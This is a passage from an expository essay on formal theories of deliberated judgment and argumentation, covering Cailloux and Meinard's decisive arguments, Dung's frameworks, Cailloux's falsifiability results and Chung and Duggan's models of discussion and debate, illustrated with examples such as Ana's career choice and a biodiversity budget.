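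They find this natural enough to treat as a requirement of rationality. The assumption that the replacement faces no new counterarguments is the doubtful part, because a longer argument gives people more to object to. The man might think that being right more often than wrong is too low a standard for planning an outdoor wedding. That objection applies only to the longer argument, because the original did not mention a standard.

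### Claims in between, and claims that conflict

No claim can be both justifiable and untenable, since an untenable claim has no decisive argument in its favour. But some claims are neither. The claim about rain would be one of them without the longer argument, because neither the forecast argument nor the objection to it is decisive.

Moods can have the same effect. Suppose that on bad days Ana thinks the argument from meaning fails because she always tires of new enthusiasms, and on good days she thinks this objection is unfair. A claim that rests only on the argument from meaning is then not justifiable, because the objection trumps the argument on bad days. The claim is not untenable either, because the objection does not trump the argument on good days. Cailloux and Meinard call a situation "clear-cut" if every claim is either justifiable or untenable, and they prove that certain conditions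 guarantee this.

Two incompatible claims can both be justifiable because one argument trumps another only by making it ineffective. In the earlier case of the two conflicting forecasts, neither forecast trumps the other, so both are decisive. The argument that the predictions exclude each other would not trump either one, because it leaves each forecast as credible as it was.

A justifiable claim may therefore have a rival with equally good support, and the person may end up accepting the rival instead. Every argument for an untenable claim fails from every perspective, and nothing ever trumps the counterarguments, so in Cailloux and Meinard's view it cannot "come back into the scene". This finality is relative to the set of arguments. On the pragmatic reading, somebody may later think of a new argument that makes an untenable claim justifiable, or one that trumps the only support for a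 justifiable claim. Either verdict is permanent only on the idealistic reading.

Cailloux has since adopted a stricter definition in *Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences* (2023). Under this definition, a person can have decisive arguments for at most one answer to a question.

### Ana's twelve claims

If Ana has only the arguments from pay and meaning, and thinks neither trumps the other, both are decisive. Each supports six of her twelve claims, and the only claim both support is that part-time ranks above the sabbatical, so eleven claims are justifiable. The remaining claim, that the sabbatical ranks above part-time, is untenable because neither argument supports it.

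If we add the argument about the old salary table, and it trumps the argument from pay from every perspective and nothing ever trumps it, then the five claims that only the argument from pay supported become untenable. The claim that part-time ranks above the sabbatical stays justifiable, because the argument from meaning also supports it. Ana's deliberated judgment is then the ranking by meaning.

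Her view of the salary table may be less settled, so that she sometimes thinks nurses' pay cannot have risen enough to matter. The argument about the table then trumps the argument from pay from some perspectives only. This stops the argument from pay being decisive, but leaves five claims that are neither justifiable nor untenable. Or she may look up the current table and find that it ranks her options in the same order. She can then add this answer to the argument from pay, as in the weather example, and if the resulting argument is decisive, eleven claims are justifiable again.

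| How the salary-table argument affects the argument from pay | Justifiable | Neither | Untenable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has not heard of it | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| It always trumps it | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| It trumps it from some perspectives only | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Ana has a decisive version that answers it | 11 | 0 | 1 |

Getting from claims to a considered set takes one more step, and the result depends on how the topic is worded. Suppose an option belongs to the set if, for each rival, the claim that it ranks above that rival is justifiable. If pay and meaning are both decisive, Ana's set is then staying, part-time and retraining, which is her pairwise set. But the topic could instead contain claims of the form "this option is the best of the four". Her two arguments support that claim only for staying and retraining, so she gets her single-argument set. By choosing the wording, an analyst decides,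 perhaps without noticing, whether compromises can be in the set. Once the argument about the salary table defeats the argument from pay, both wordings leave only retraining.

### Dung's argumentation frameworks

Cailloux and Meinard drew on a computer science theory from Dung's (1995) *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. In this theory, an argumentation framework is a set of arguments with a binary relation called attack. The theory uses only the pattern of attacks between arguments, not their content.

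Dung begins with two people whose countries are at war, arguing over who is to blame for the lack of negotiations. The first says his government can't negotiate with the other's government because it doesn't recognise his. The second replies that the first's government doesn't recognise hers either. The first answers that her government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. The complaint and the reply attack each other, and the charge of terrorism attacks the reply. Ana's arguments can have the same pattern: the arguments from pay and from meaning attack each other, and the argument about the salary table attacks the argument from pay.

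A set of arguments $S$ is conflict-free if no argument in $S$ attacks any argument in $S$. $S$ defends an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. Dung calls $S$ admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. A preferred extension is an admissible set that is not contained in any larger admissible set. Every framework has at least one preferred extension, though it may be the empty set.

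The grounded extension is more cautious. Let $F(S)$ be the set of arguments that $S$ defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set for which $F(S) = S$. If each argument has only finitely many attackers, we can find it by starting with the empty set and applying $F$ repeatedly. For Ana,

$$F(\varnothing) = \{\text{table}\}, \qquad F(\{\text{table}\}) = \{\text{table}, \text{meaning}\},$$

and applying $F$ again adds nothing. Nothing attacks the argument about the table, which then defends the argument from meaning against the argument from pay. The same set is her only preferred extension.

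Without the table, the arguments about pay and meaning attack each other and nothing decides between them. In the textbook example, one argument is that Richard Nixon was a Quaker and therefore a pacifist, and the other is that he was a Republican and therefore not a pacifist. There are two preferred extensions, each containing one of the arguments, and the grounded extension is empty.

Dung associates preferred extensions with a credulous reasoner and the grounded extension with a sceptical one. In *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon calls an argument credulously acceptable if at least one preferred extension contains it, and sceptically acceptable if every preferred extension does. Dung proves that if a framework has no infinite chain of attacks, which also rules out cycles, its grounded extension is its only preferred extension, so scepticism and credulity can differ only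 in frameworks with such a chain.

The grounded extension can leave out conclusions that every preferred extension supports. Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, gives the example of Brigt Rykkje, who may be Dutch, because he was born in Holland, or Norwegian, because he has a Norwegian name. Either nationality is a reason to think he likes ice skating. The arguments about nationality attack each other, so the grounded extension contains neither, but each preferred extension contains an argument that he likes skating. Similarly, when Ana's only considerations are pay and meaning, every preferred extension supports her claim that part-time ranks above the sabbatical, but the grounded extension leaves it out.

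Prakken thinks the choice between scepticism and credulity depends on the purpose. A judge should be sceptical about whether a suspect is guilty, while a software agent with two conflicting goals is better off pursuing one than neither. Ana has to do something next year, so credulity suits her better. Cailloux and Meinard's justifiable claims are also closer to credulous, since they include both sides of a deadlock.

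### Attack compared with trumping

Users of Dung's theory must specify which arguments attack which before they can get any results, and researchers often compute these attacks from the logical form of the arguments. Cailloux and Meinard doubt that there is always an objective fact about whether one argument attacks another. They also consider it superfluous to determine this when the aim is to find out what one person thinks.

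An argument can attack another without trumping it. Prakken distinguishes attacks on an argument's premises, on its conclusion, and on the step from premises to conclusion. The salary table attacks a premise, and the remark that forecasts are often wrong attacks the step from prediction to rain. Either attack, if it succeeds, leaves the original argument with no force, as trumping requires. An argument for the opposite conclusion may still leave the original with some force, so the arguments from pay and meaning can attack each other although neither trumps the other.

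Dung's theory handles replies more simply. In the weather example, the reply attacks the objection, which attacks the forecast argument, so the grounded extension contains the reply and the forecast argument. Nobody has to construct a longer argument or assume that one exists. But this relies on the strong assumption that once people accept the reply, the forecast argument regains its full force. Cailloux and Meinard instead let the person say whether the longer argument convinces him.

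Extensions also group claims that can be held together. When pay and meaning are both decisive, Ana's deliberated judgment includes the claims that staying ranks above retraining, retraining above part-time, and part-time above staying. Each claim is justifiable, but together they form a cycle. Dung's preferred extensions would separate the claims based on pay from those based on meaning, so Ana could adopt either ranking as a whole. A list of justifiable claims lacks this grouping, which someone needs to form a coherent plan.

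Bench-Capon's frameworks come closer to the person's own view. In them, an attack succeeds unless the audience prefers the value behind the attacked argument to the value behind the attacking one. In his example, one person argues that income tax should rise because this would promote equality, and another that it should not because enterprise deserves its reward. The arguments attack each other, but neither person has to withdraw theirs, because they rank equality and enterprise differently. Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if it belongs to the preferred extension under every ranking of the values, and subjectively acceptable if it does so under only some.

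This resembles the distinction between every perspective and some perspective, but the two approaches can disagree, because Bench-Capon requires only that an argument have a successful defence under each ranking of values, while Cailloux and Meinard require that nothing trump it under any perspective. Suppose that $a$ attacks $b$, $b$ attacks $c$ and $c$ attacks $a$, where $a$ and $b$ promote equality and $c$ promotes enterprise. If the audience puts enterprise first, $b$'s attack on $c$ fails, so $c$ is acceptable. If it puts equality first, $c$'s attack on $a$ fails and $a$ defeats $b$, so $c$ is again acceptable, and therefore objectively acceptable. If we treat the two rankings as perspectives and say that one argument trumps another when its attack succeeds, $b$ trumps $c$ when equality comes first, so $c$ is not decisive.

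*Balancing for Agent Decision Making through Argumentation* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also applies Dung's theory directly to options, treating them as the arguments and deriving attacks from pairwise comparisons. It formalises an ethical theory by Tucker in which reasons have two kinds of weight. Justifying weight helps make an option permissible, and requiring weight helps make its rivals impermissible. One option beats another if its requiring weight exceeds the other's justifying weight, and an option is permissible only if no other option beats it.

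In their example, a child is trapped in a burning building, and you can save the child and suffer severe burns, stand by, or keep a promise to meet a friend at a café. Saving the child has a requiring weight of 100 against standing by, but avoiding the burns gives standing by a justifying weight of 500, so saving the child does not beat it. Keeping the promise does beat standing by, because it has a requiring weight of 25 and standing by has a justifying weight of 0 against it. Nothing beats saving the child or keeping the promise, so both are maximal options and both are permissible.

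Defence is less convincing for options than for arguments. If $x$ beats $y$, $y$ beats $z$ and there are no other comparisons, the grounded extension contains both $x$ and $z$, because $x$ defends $z$ by beating $y$. The set of maximal options contains only $x$. When a reply trumps an objection, the objection no longer counts against anything. But $y$ is still better than $z$ even though $x$ is better than $y$, so a person comparing these options would have no reason to readmit $z$. A definition of the considered set should therefore allow a reply to reinstate an argument, but not allow an option to be reinstated because another option beats its rival.

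In Cailloux and Meinard's definition, trumping holds only between arguments. With this definition, an analyst can simply ask a client whether she thinks one argument trumps another. But the client can answer only from her current perspective, and whether an argument is decisive depends on all of her perspectives.

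## Testing a claim about someone's deliberated judgment

If an analyst asks Ana whether the argument about the salary table trumps the argument from pay, she answers from her perspective at that moment. Her answer shows only that the first argument does, or does not, trump the second from at least one perspective. No number of answers can show that it always or never does, because Ana would have to answer from every perspective open to her, and Cailloux and Meinard remark that a client who could do that would probably not need an analyst.

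One answer from Ana can therefore show that an argument is not decisive, but nothing she says can show that an argument is decisive, so the analyst has to test claims about her deliberated judgment indirectly.

### The analyst's model

In Cailloux and Meinard's procedure, the analyst builds a model by listing arguments, what he thinks each one supports, and which others he thinks it trumps. The model is valid if the claims it supports are exactly those in the client's deliberated judgment. It doesn't have to match her opinion of every argument, so two models that use different arguments can both be valid.

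Suppose a client wants to know whether to grow carrots, lettuce or pumpkins in his backyard. The analyst scores each vegetable on two criteria, adds the scores, and writes each comparison as a sentence, such as "Carrots are a better choice than lettuce because their total is higher." If the analyst expects no objections, his model contains only these sentences and no counterarguments.

Validity depends on something that the analyst cannot observe, so Cailloux and Meinard add a standard that he can check, which they call operational validity. A model is operationally valid if it meets three requirements:

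- Whenever the model uses an argument to support a claim, the client agrees that the argument supports it.
- For every possible counterargument to that argument, either there is a perspective from which she denies that it trumps the argument, or the model has a reply that she agrees trumps the counterargument.
- For every argument that supports a claim outside the model, the model has a counterargument that she agrees trumps it.

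Each check needs only one answer from the gardener, because it concerns what she thinks from at least one perspective. If she thinks the two criteria should not count equally, and that this trumps the argument about totals, the analyst has to find a reply that she accepts or change the model.

A model can pass this test without being valid. In the earlier weather example, someone objects that forecasts are often wrong, and there is a reply to that objection. Suppose the forecast is the only argument for rain. A model that supports the claim about rain and uses the reply against the objection is operationally valid. A model that leaves the claim out and uses the objection against the forecast argument is also operationally valid, even though it disagrees with the first model about rain, because the test requires a counterargument to the forecast but allows that counterargument to have an answer.

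Now suppose the longer argument, which includes the reply, also exists and is decisive. The model without rain then fails because it has nothing that trumps the longer argument. Whether the analyst can trust the test therefore depends on which arguments exist and how the client responds to them.

### Four conditions and what they guarantee

Cailloux and Meinard's first theorem gives four conditions under which the analyst can trust it.

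*Answerability* concerns changes of mind. It requires that if one argument trumps another from some perspectives but not all, some argument trumps the first from at least one perspective. Suppose Ana's objection that she always tires of new enthusiasms trumps the argument from meaning only on bad days. Her mood alone doesn't satisfy the condition, but it is satisfied if something can trump the objection, for example that she has played the cello for twenty years. Nothing trumps a decisive argument, so under answerability, a decisive argument that trumps another from one perspective trumps it from every perspective.

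The longer weather argument relies on *closure under reinstatement*. This is the assumption that if an objection to an argument has a decisive reply, the argument can be replaced by one that supports the same conclusion and is not open to that objection or any new one.

*Bounded width* means that no argument has infinitely many counterarguments. *Bounded length* means that no chain of arguments trumping one another goes on forever, which also rules out cycles.

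If all four conditions hold, the situation is clear-cut, meaning that every claim is either justifiable or untenable. It also follows that at least one operationally valid model exists and that every such model is valid. Two analysts whose models are both operationally valid must therefore agree on what the client's deliberated judgment contains.

The last of these guarantees follows when the situation is clear-cut. Suppose the model uses an argument $a$ to support a claim. By the test, every counterargument either fails to trump $a$ from some perspective or has a reply that trumps it. So no decisive argument always trumps $a$, which means the claim is not untenable and must be justifiable. If the model leaves a claim out, each argument for it has a counterargument that trumps it from at least one perspective, so none of those arguments is decisive and the claim is not justifiable.

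Most of the proof shows that the situation is clear-cut. An argument is defended if decisive arguments together trump all its counterarguments. Because of bounded width, a finite number of these defenders is enough. By closure under reinstatement, we can replace the argument with one that serves the same purpose but avoids one of the counterarguments. The replacement faces no new counterarguments, so the defenders still trump those that remain. Repeating this step removes the counterarguments one at a time until nothing trumps the latest replacement, which is therefore decisive.

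That leaves arguments that are neither defended nor trumped by a decisive argument. Such an argument must have a counterargument that no decisive argument trumps. The counterargument can't be defended either, since it would then have a decisive replacement, and that replacement would trump the original argument. So the counterargument is also neither defended nor trumped by a decisive argument. The same reasoning then applies to one of its own counterarguments, and so on without end, which bounded length rules out.

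Every argument therefore either has a decisive replacement or loses to a decisive argument. In the second case, answerability implies that it always loses to that decisive argument. A claim is justifiable if at least one argument for it has a decisive replacement, and untenable if none does.

### The biodiversity budget

Cailloux and Meinard give the example of a politician preparing for an election who wonders whether to propose raising public spending on biodiversity conservation until it ranks above foreign relations in the State budget. An earlier survey by Meinard and two colleagues found that the public ranks biodiversity below retirement schemes and public transport but above foreign relations, security and culture. The argument for the reform is that it should win votes because it is in line with the findings of a large survey designed to track the preferences people express when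 they vote.

The analyst searches the economic literature and finds two objections, each with a reply.

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| The survey's measure is much rougher than standard methods such as contingent valuation (asking people what they would pay), so it is not a credible guide to policy. | People make no everyday decisions about biodiversity, so their preferences about it are probably rough, and very precise measurements are a weakness. |
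| Biodiversity as such is too abstract to value. Standard methods value concrete objects and projects. | Abstract notions like biodiversity influence many people's decisions, so it is a mistake to refuse to value them. |

He asks the politician whether the survey argument supports the reform. He then asks whether the objection about roughness trumps the survey argument and, if she says it does, whether the reply trumps the objection. He does the same for the objection about abstraction, then checks that nothing else in his collection trumps the survey argument. The collection has eight arguments in total, including three longer versions of the survey argument: two that each include one of the replies, and one that includes both. The proof requires these longer versions as replacements. Including the reply about roughness removes the objection about roughness, and including the other reply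 as well removes the objection about abstraction.

If she answers as he expects and the four conditions hold, he can conclude that the reform belongs to her deliberated judgment. But he has tested the model only against arguments he knows, and operational validity requires testing it against all arguments. He would have to assume that no other argument trumps any of the eight or supports the reform. Cailloux and Meinard, who describe the conditions as "quite heroic", call this assumption unrealistic, since a slight rewording of the objection about roughness would probably trump the survey argument too. They also doubt the bounded length condition, because badly worded arguments might confuse her into saying that each of three arguments trumps the next in a circle.

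### Clear and covering arguments

The second theorem requires less than the first. The analyst picks a set of arguments, which must be "clear and covering" but can be a small part of everything anyone could say. The conditions apply mainly to that set.

The set must satisfy versions of the original four conditions. Answerability and closure under reinstatement carry over with little change. The condition on width now limits the number of replies, not the number of objections. If decisive arguments in the set can defend a member, some fixed number of them must be enough. An objection that depends on a figure may come in infinitely many versions, each with a slightly different figure, and one reply may deal with them all. The condition on length limits how many times in a row someone can move from one member of the set to another by one or two steps of trumping. Confusing arguments outside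 the set can harmlessly trump each other in circles, as long as the circles do not run through the set.

The set is covering only if every argument outside it is unnecessary. An outside argument is unnecessary if some argument in the set trumps it, or if arguments in the set can support the same claims and trump the same members of the set. In both cases, the arguments that make it unnecessary must be ones that no decisive argument in the set trumps. For example, a reworded objection about roughness is unnecessary because the reply to the original objection also trumps the new version.

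If a clear and covering set exists, all three guarantees hold again, and the analyst has to test his model only against arguments in the set. For the politician, this could mean a short interview. The theorem also means that the analyst does not need to repeat the test when new research appears after she has received advice, provided the set still covers the topic once the new arguments are included.

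The weak point is that the analyst must have reason to believe that the set covers arguments he has never heard. This is easier to justify for rewordings of known arguments than for new objections. Suppose someone objects that people who rank biodiversity highly in surveys rarely vote for parties that promise to protect it. None of the eight arguments is a reply to this. If the politician thinks the objection trumps the survey argument, the set is not covering and the analyst's conclusion may be wrong, which he could not have foreseen from her earlier answers.

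Cailloux and Meinard show in their appendix that a set of arguments contains a clear and covering subset exactly when it contains enough decisive arguments to settle every claim in the topic. For the set of all arguments, this means that the situation is clear-cut. So no weaker assumption could deliver a clear-cut situation, but the theorem's assumption that a clear and covering set exists already implies that every claim is either justifiable or untenable. The practical benefit is that the analyst can stop after a limited number of questions.

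Where no such set exists, Cailloux and Meinard think that the definition of deliberated judgment still holds and that decision support is still possible. The analyst can look for decisive arguments directly, but has no guarantee that a model which passes the test is valid.

### Axioms, hypotheses or rules

Cailloux and Meinard offer three ways to understand the conditions.

One reading treats them as axioms, or minimal requirements on how a reasonable person handles arguments. They think closure under reinstatement suits this reading best. Someone who accepts a decisive reply to an objection, but would reject every version of the original argument that included the reply, seems to be making a mistake. But such an axiom specifies how the politician ought to reason, and if she reasons differently, the theorem does not apply to her.

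The conditions could also be empirical hypotheses. If researchers found that the overwhelming majority of people respond to the eight biodiversity arguments as the theorem requires, that would be good evidence that this politician does too. The limits on width and length are easy to read this way. Cailloux and Meinard have not done such studies and do not address the difficulties of doing them.

Finally, the conditions could be rules of procedure. The analyst would explain them to the politician and ask her to follow them. For answerability, she would promise not to change her mind because of her mood or anything else that is not an argument. If she later decides that the promise was a mistake, the process fails. The advantage of this reading is that she has agreed to the standards the analyst applies to her. But she can control what she says in the interview more easily than what she finds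 convincing, so a model could pass because she is keeping her word on a day when the argument no longer persuades her.

The analyst can mix the readings, for example by treating closure as an axiom and answerability as a rule. The conclusion is then only as secure as the least secure reading.

### Sequences of arguments

In *Falsifiability of theories of deliberated preferences*, Cailloux replaces trumping with what a person chooses after hearing certain arguments in a certain order, which is easier to observe. The person can pick either of two options or have no preference. His running example is whether to teach with a flipped classroom, in which students study the material before class and apply it in class.

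A person's attitude is a complete list of what she would choose after every finite sequence of arguments, including the empty one. Her choice after the empty sequence is her shallow preference. An argument $a$ is decisive for an option $x$ if it convinces her whenever it is among the last two arguments she has heard:

$$\text{she chooses } x \text{ after every sequence } (\ldots, a) \text{ and every sequence } (\ldots, a, b).$$

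An argument $a$ is decisive if it convinces her whatever she heard before it, and she stays convinced after any one further argument $b$. Her deliberated preference is the option for which there is a decisive argument. If there is no such argument, she has no deliberated preference. This is different from having "no preference" as her deliberated answer, which requires a decisive argument that neither option is better.

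At most one option can win. Suppose $a$ is decisive for the flipped classroom and $b$ is decisive for the traditional approach. If she hears $a$ and then $b$, both are among the last two arguments, so she would have to choose both options, which is impossible because she makes only one choice.

The proof depends on requiring a decisive argument to convince the person whenever it is one of the last two she hears. If it only had to convince her when it came last, someone who always agreed with the latest speaker could have decisive arguments on both sides. Under Cailloux's definition, such a person has no deliberated preference. In one of his examples, a teacher chooses the flipped classroom after hearing $a_1$ and then $a_2$, but rejects it after hearing them in the reverse order. Both arguments are among the last two in both sequences, so neither is decisive for the teacher.

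This definition loses some information that Cailloux and Meinard's captures. Their definition allowed both of the conflicting weather forecasts to be decisive. Under the new one, at most one can be, and presumably neither is if the person trusts them equally. If Ana had to choose between staying and retraining, she would get at most one answer, and a deadlock between pay and meaning would appear either as no answer or as a decisive argument for indifference.

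The new definition is also less demanding in one respect, because a decisive argument must survive any one reply but not two in a row. If Ana hears a decisive argument for retraining and then two others, the definition allows her to go back to preferring to stay. Hearing the decisive argument again would bring her back to retraining, but a preference that needs such reminders may not be one she stands by after considering everything.

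### What a theory can establish

Choices are easier to observe than trumping, but an analyst still can't observe most of a person's attitude, because nobody can unhear an argument. Once Ana has heard the argument from pay, no one can find out what she would have chosen after hearing only the argument from meaning. The analyst sees each person's choice before any arguments, after one, after two, and so on, in a single order. In Cailloux's classroom example there are fifty arguments, which have about $3 \times 10^{64}$ possible orders, and the analyst can observe each teacher in only one of them. Different teachers can hear the arguments in different orders, but applying one teacher's results to another requires a theory about how people respond.

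Cailloux uses "theory" to mean any claim that rules out at least one possible combination of everyone's attitudes. He then asks which properties a theory can have.

A theory is anonymous if it does not single anyone out. "Everybody makes the same choice after hearing $a_1$" is anonymous, and "Olivier never changes his mind after hearing $a_1$" is not.

A theory is indicative if, together with some possible observations of a person, it implies that she has a deliberated preference and rules out at least one of the three possible answers. An example is "anyone who chooses the flipped classroom after hearing $a_1$ and then $a_2$ has a deliberated preference for it". The theory that Olivier never changes his mind is not indicative, because it leaves open what he would choose in the end. Decision support needs indicative theories because the analyst wants to infer from a few reactions what the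 client would stand by.

A theory is verifiable if some possible observations would prove it. Cailloux proves that when there are at least two arguments, no indicative theory is verifiable. Suppose Ana chooses retraining before hearing any argument, again after hearing the argument from meaning, and again after then hearing the argument from pay. If she had heard about pay first, she might have chosen to stay, and kept to that choice after hearing about meaning. In that case neither argument is decisive, and she has no deliberated preference. Her actual choices would be the same whether or not this is so, so they can't prove that she has a deliberated preference for retraining.

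Taken literally, Cailloux's definitions allow an exception. An example is the theory that the flipped classroom is Olivier's deliberated preference if he chooses it after hearing $a_1$ and then $a_2$. This theory is indicative, but if he chooses the traditional approach after hearing those arguments, his choice verifies it, because the "if" part is false. Verifying the theory this way doesn't help us find out what Olivier prefers, so the exception has no practical importance. Observations of a person's choices never prove on their own that she has a deliberated preference.

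If nobody can verify a useful theory, the next best thing is to be able to refute it when it is false. Cailloux therefore requires that, whatever people's attitudes are, if the theory is false, the analyst must be able to make an observation that refutes it. Cailloux's first definition, which calls a theory falsifiable if some possible observations would contradict it, is too weak because it accepts theories with untestable parts. For example, no one can refute the claim that Olivier would choose the flipped classroom after hearing $a_1$ alone or after hearing $a_2$ alone, since testing one half makes the other half untestable. If we add the claim that Alexis will choose the flipped classroom after hearing $a_1$, the combined theory counts as falsifiable because Alexis might not, although the part about Olivier is still untestable.

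Chambers, Echenique and Shmaya (2010), in *The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content*, had drawn the same distinction for economic theories in general. They call a theory falsifiable if some data would refute it, and falsifiably complete if data could refute it whenever it is false. The theory that people maximise a utility function is falsifiable but not falsifiably complete. For example, someone might always prefer the bundle with more of one good, however small the difference, and consider a second good only to break ties. If the goods are perfectly divisible, no utility function represents these preferences, but no finite set of choices could show this.

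They also recall the philosopher Karl Popper's example of swans. One sighting of a black swan refutes "all swans are white" and verifies "there is a non-white swan". The claim that Ana has a deliberated preference for retraining combines both forms, because it means that *there is* an argument that convinces her after *every* sequence of arguments in which it is one of the last two. One observation cannot verify this claim, and it can be false even if no available observation refutes it.

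For example, suppose one argument is that nursing would mean more to Ana than her present job, and another is that nurses earn enough to live on. After hearing either one alone, she still wants to stay in her job, but once she has heard both, in either order, she always chooses to retrain. Neither argument is decisive, since neither convinces her by itself, so she has no deliberated preference. The analyst can present only one of the arguments to Ana first. If he starts with meaning, he sees that this argument is not decisive, but everything else he sees is consistent with the earnings argument being decisive. If he starts with earnings, he sees that the earnings argument is not decisive, but everything else is consistent with the argument about meaning being decisive.

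This case also suggests a problem with the definition, since Ana would apparently endorse retraining after deliberation. If the analyst adds a single argument that makes both points, that argument may be decisive, and she then has the expected preference. As with the longer weather argument, the result depends on whether someone has combined the separate points into one argument.

Theories that make weaker claims are easier to test. *Directional Revision under Two-Horizon Deliberation* (Ertemel, 2026) compares a person's choices before and after an intervention that draws attention to one of two fixed rankings of the consequences. The theory allows her choice between two options to change only in favour of the one that does better on the emphasised ranking. If the intervention emphasised meaning, Ana could switch from staying to working part-time, but the reverse switch would refute the theory.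 This test needs only two observations of the same person. The theory also implies that if a series of interventions puts more and more emphasis on meaning, Ana never returns to an option she has abandoned. Ertemel does not assume that a later choice corrects a mistake, so the theory does not identify which of Ana's choices she would stand by.

Cailloux also gives a sufficient condition for a true, anonymous and indicative theory to exist. In the classroom example, at least one teacher must have a deliberated preference for the flipped classroom. There must also be a finite list of arguments that includes, for every teacher without that preference, an argument that is decisive for that teacher in favour of another answer. One such theory is that any teacher who still chooses the flipped classroom after each argument on the list has a deliberated preference for it. This is true because a teacher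 without that preference would give a different answer after hearing the argument that is decisive for them.

An analyst can learn someone's deliberated preference by presenting a fixed list of arguments and observing whether she changes her mind. The condition for this is demanding because it requires everyone to have a deliberated preference and one finite list to contain a decisive argument for each person who disagrees. An analyst who has the list still cannot verify that it meets the condition.

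In 2023 Cailloux left open whether people's attitudes could be such that no true theory is both indicative and falsifiable. If so, any theory that told an analyst something about those people's deliberated preferences would be either false or impossible to test fully. In *Studying deliberated preferences*, the abstract of a June 2025 talk, he argues that falsification is necessary because so little is observable, and promises both possibility and impossibility results. His *Curriculum vitae* from LAMSADE, the Paris laboratory where he works, lists articles up to 2025 but none that sets out these results.

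## The order of arguments, cycles and where deliberation stops

Cailloux's definition depends on what a person would choose after each sequence of arguments, but it does not explain how she gets from one choice to the next. One way to explain this is to treat deliberation as a process in which she always has a provisional choice, and an argument can make her replace it with another option. Such a process may always stop at the same option, stop at different options depending on the order of the arguments, or never stop.

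Chung and Duggan (2020), in *A Formal Theory of Democratic Deliberation*, study processes of this kind. They write $p(x, y)$ for the set of arguments that are effective for option $x$ against option $y$. For Ana,

$$p(\text{stay}, \text{retrain}) = \{\text{pay}\}, \qquad p(\text{retrain}, \text{stay}) = \{\text{meaning}\},$$

and $p(\text{part-time}, \text{sabbatical})$ contains both arguments. No argument can be effective in both directions. Most of their results also assume that every argument favours one option in each pair, and does so transitively, so that each argument amounts to a ranking, as Ana's do. Many real arguments are less complete. A faster lift is a reason to choose one flat over another, but it has no bearing on a house without a lift. In such cases Chung and Duggan suggest adding a tie-breaker to the argument, such as floor space.

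### Myopic and constructive discussion

A discussion starts with one option as the status quo. In each round, someone proposes an option and gives an argument for it. In a *myopic discussion*, the new option replaces the status quo whenever the argument succeeds, regardless of earlier rounds. There is no last round, and every proposal that could succeed against some option keeps coming up.

Suppose Ana plans at first to stay. Someone proposes retraining because it would mean more to her, and she switches. Someone else points out that staying pays better, and she switches back. Then the argument from meaning comes up again, and she keeps switching forever. Chung and Duggan prove that a myopic discussion can settle on an option only if no argument favours any rival over it. Such an option belongs to the uncontested set, which is empty in Ana's case.

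A myopic discussion can also keep returning to an option that is plainly worse than another. Ana could switch from staying to the sabbatical because of meaning, switch back because of pay, and later repeat both switches, even though part-time is better than the sabbatical on both meaning and pay.

*Constructive discussion* adds the rule that once an argument has supported an option as the status quo, it can later bring in only options that it ranks higher. Each argument can therefore only move up its own ranking, so with finitely many arguments and options the process must end. It ends at an option that some argument ranks first, because if the last argument to succeed ranked another option higher, it could still bring that option in.

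Suppose Ana starts from part-time and hears the argument from pay first. She switches to staying, then hears the argument from meaning and switches to retraining. The argument from pay can't bring her back to staying, because it has already supported staying and ranks nothing above it. So she ends at retraining. If she hears the argument from meaning first, she ends at staying.

Chung and Duggan prove that the same is true in general. An option is the end point of some constructive discussion if and only if it comes first on some argument, so the possible end points are exactly the single-argument set.

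### From a group to one person

Chung and Duggan ask when deliberation can make a group's decision legitimate, and they assume that everyone in the group agrees about which options each argument favours. This assumption is easier to accept for one person, since Ana only has to agree with herself. Either kind of discussion can have a single participant.

The rule of constructive discussion is harder to justify for one person than for a group. In a meeting, a chair can refuse to hear a point that has already had its full effect. Ana would have to apply the rule to herself and refuse to change her mind because of pay again once it has led her to choose staying. But when she switches to retraining because of meaning, she has learned nothing that weakens the argument from pay. If she stops there, she does so because of the rule, and she may have no reason of her own to follow it.

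The model also has no relation like trumping. The argument about the old salary table does not rank Ana's options, so the model can use it only as a reason to remove the argument from pay before the discussion starts. If the argument from pay is removed, the order no longer matters, because the argument from meaning is the only one left and every discussion ends at retraining.

### A debate between two advisers

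In the third kind of deliberation, *debate*, two people with opposite preferences take turns deciding what to propose. They remember every earlier round, follow the rule of constructive discussion, and care only about which option the debate ends at. Chung and Duggan prove that when both play as well as they can, the debate ends at the same option whatever the status quo was.

If the number of arguments is odd and each argument's top-ranked option is listed in order of one debater's preferences, the debate ends at the option in the middle of the list.

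To see how this works, suppose Ana has a third argument, from free time, which ranks part-time first, then the sabbatical, staying and retraining. She has two advisers. The cautious one would most like her to stay, then to go part-time, then to take the sabbatical, and would least like her to retrain. The bold one has the opposite preferences. If the cautious adviser speaks first, the debate can go like this:

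| Round | Adviser | Proposal | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cautious | retrain | meaning |
| 2 | Bold | stay | pay |
| 3 | Cautious | part-time | free time |

Each adviser begins by proposing the other's favourite. If the cautious adviser had opened with staying, the bold one would have replied with part-time, citing free time. Only the argument from meaning would then have been left, and it would have moved Ana to retraining, which the cautious adviser likes least. She instead proposes retraining herself, which uses up the argument from meaning while two others remain. The bold adviser then faces the same problem, because if he leaves retraining in place, the cautious adviser will bring in part-time, and the argument from pay will then move Ana to staying. So he uses up the argument from pay, and only free time remains.

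Chung and Duggan think that debate gives a decision more legitimacy than either kind of discussion. The outcome doesn't depend on where the debate starts, it ranks first under at least one argument, and the two sides make roughly equal concessions. Equal concessions are good when two citizens have to live under the same policy, but Ana has no reason to want a fair compromise between her advisers.

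The outcome also depends on things that should not matter to Ana. Part-time wins only because both advisers rank it between staying and retraining. If one adviser ranked part-time first, staying second and retraining third, and the other had the opposite order, the debate would end at staying, even though Ana's arguments would be the same. The number of arguments also matters. If someone splits the argument from pay into separate arguments about salary, pension and job security, each ranking staying first, then staying is first on three of the five arguments and the debate ends there. With an even number of arguments, the first speaker may have an advantage. If Ana has only the arguments from pay and meaning, the adviser who speaks first gets their preferred outcome.

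### When no option is maximal

The cycles described so far arise from hearing one argument at a time. Someone who considers all the arguments together but compares the options two at a time can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Bernheim and Rangel avoided such cycles by using choices from menus of more than two options.

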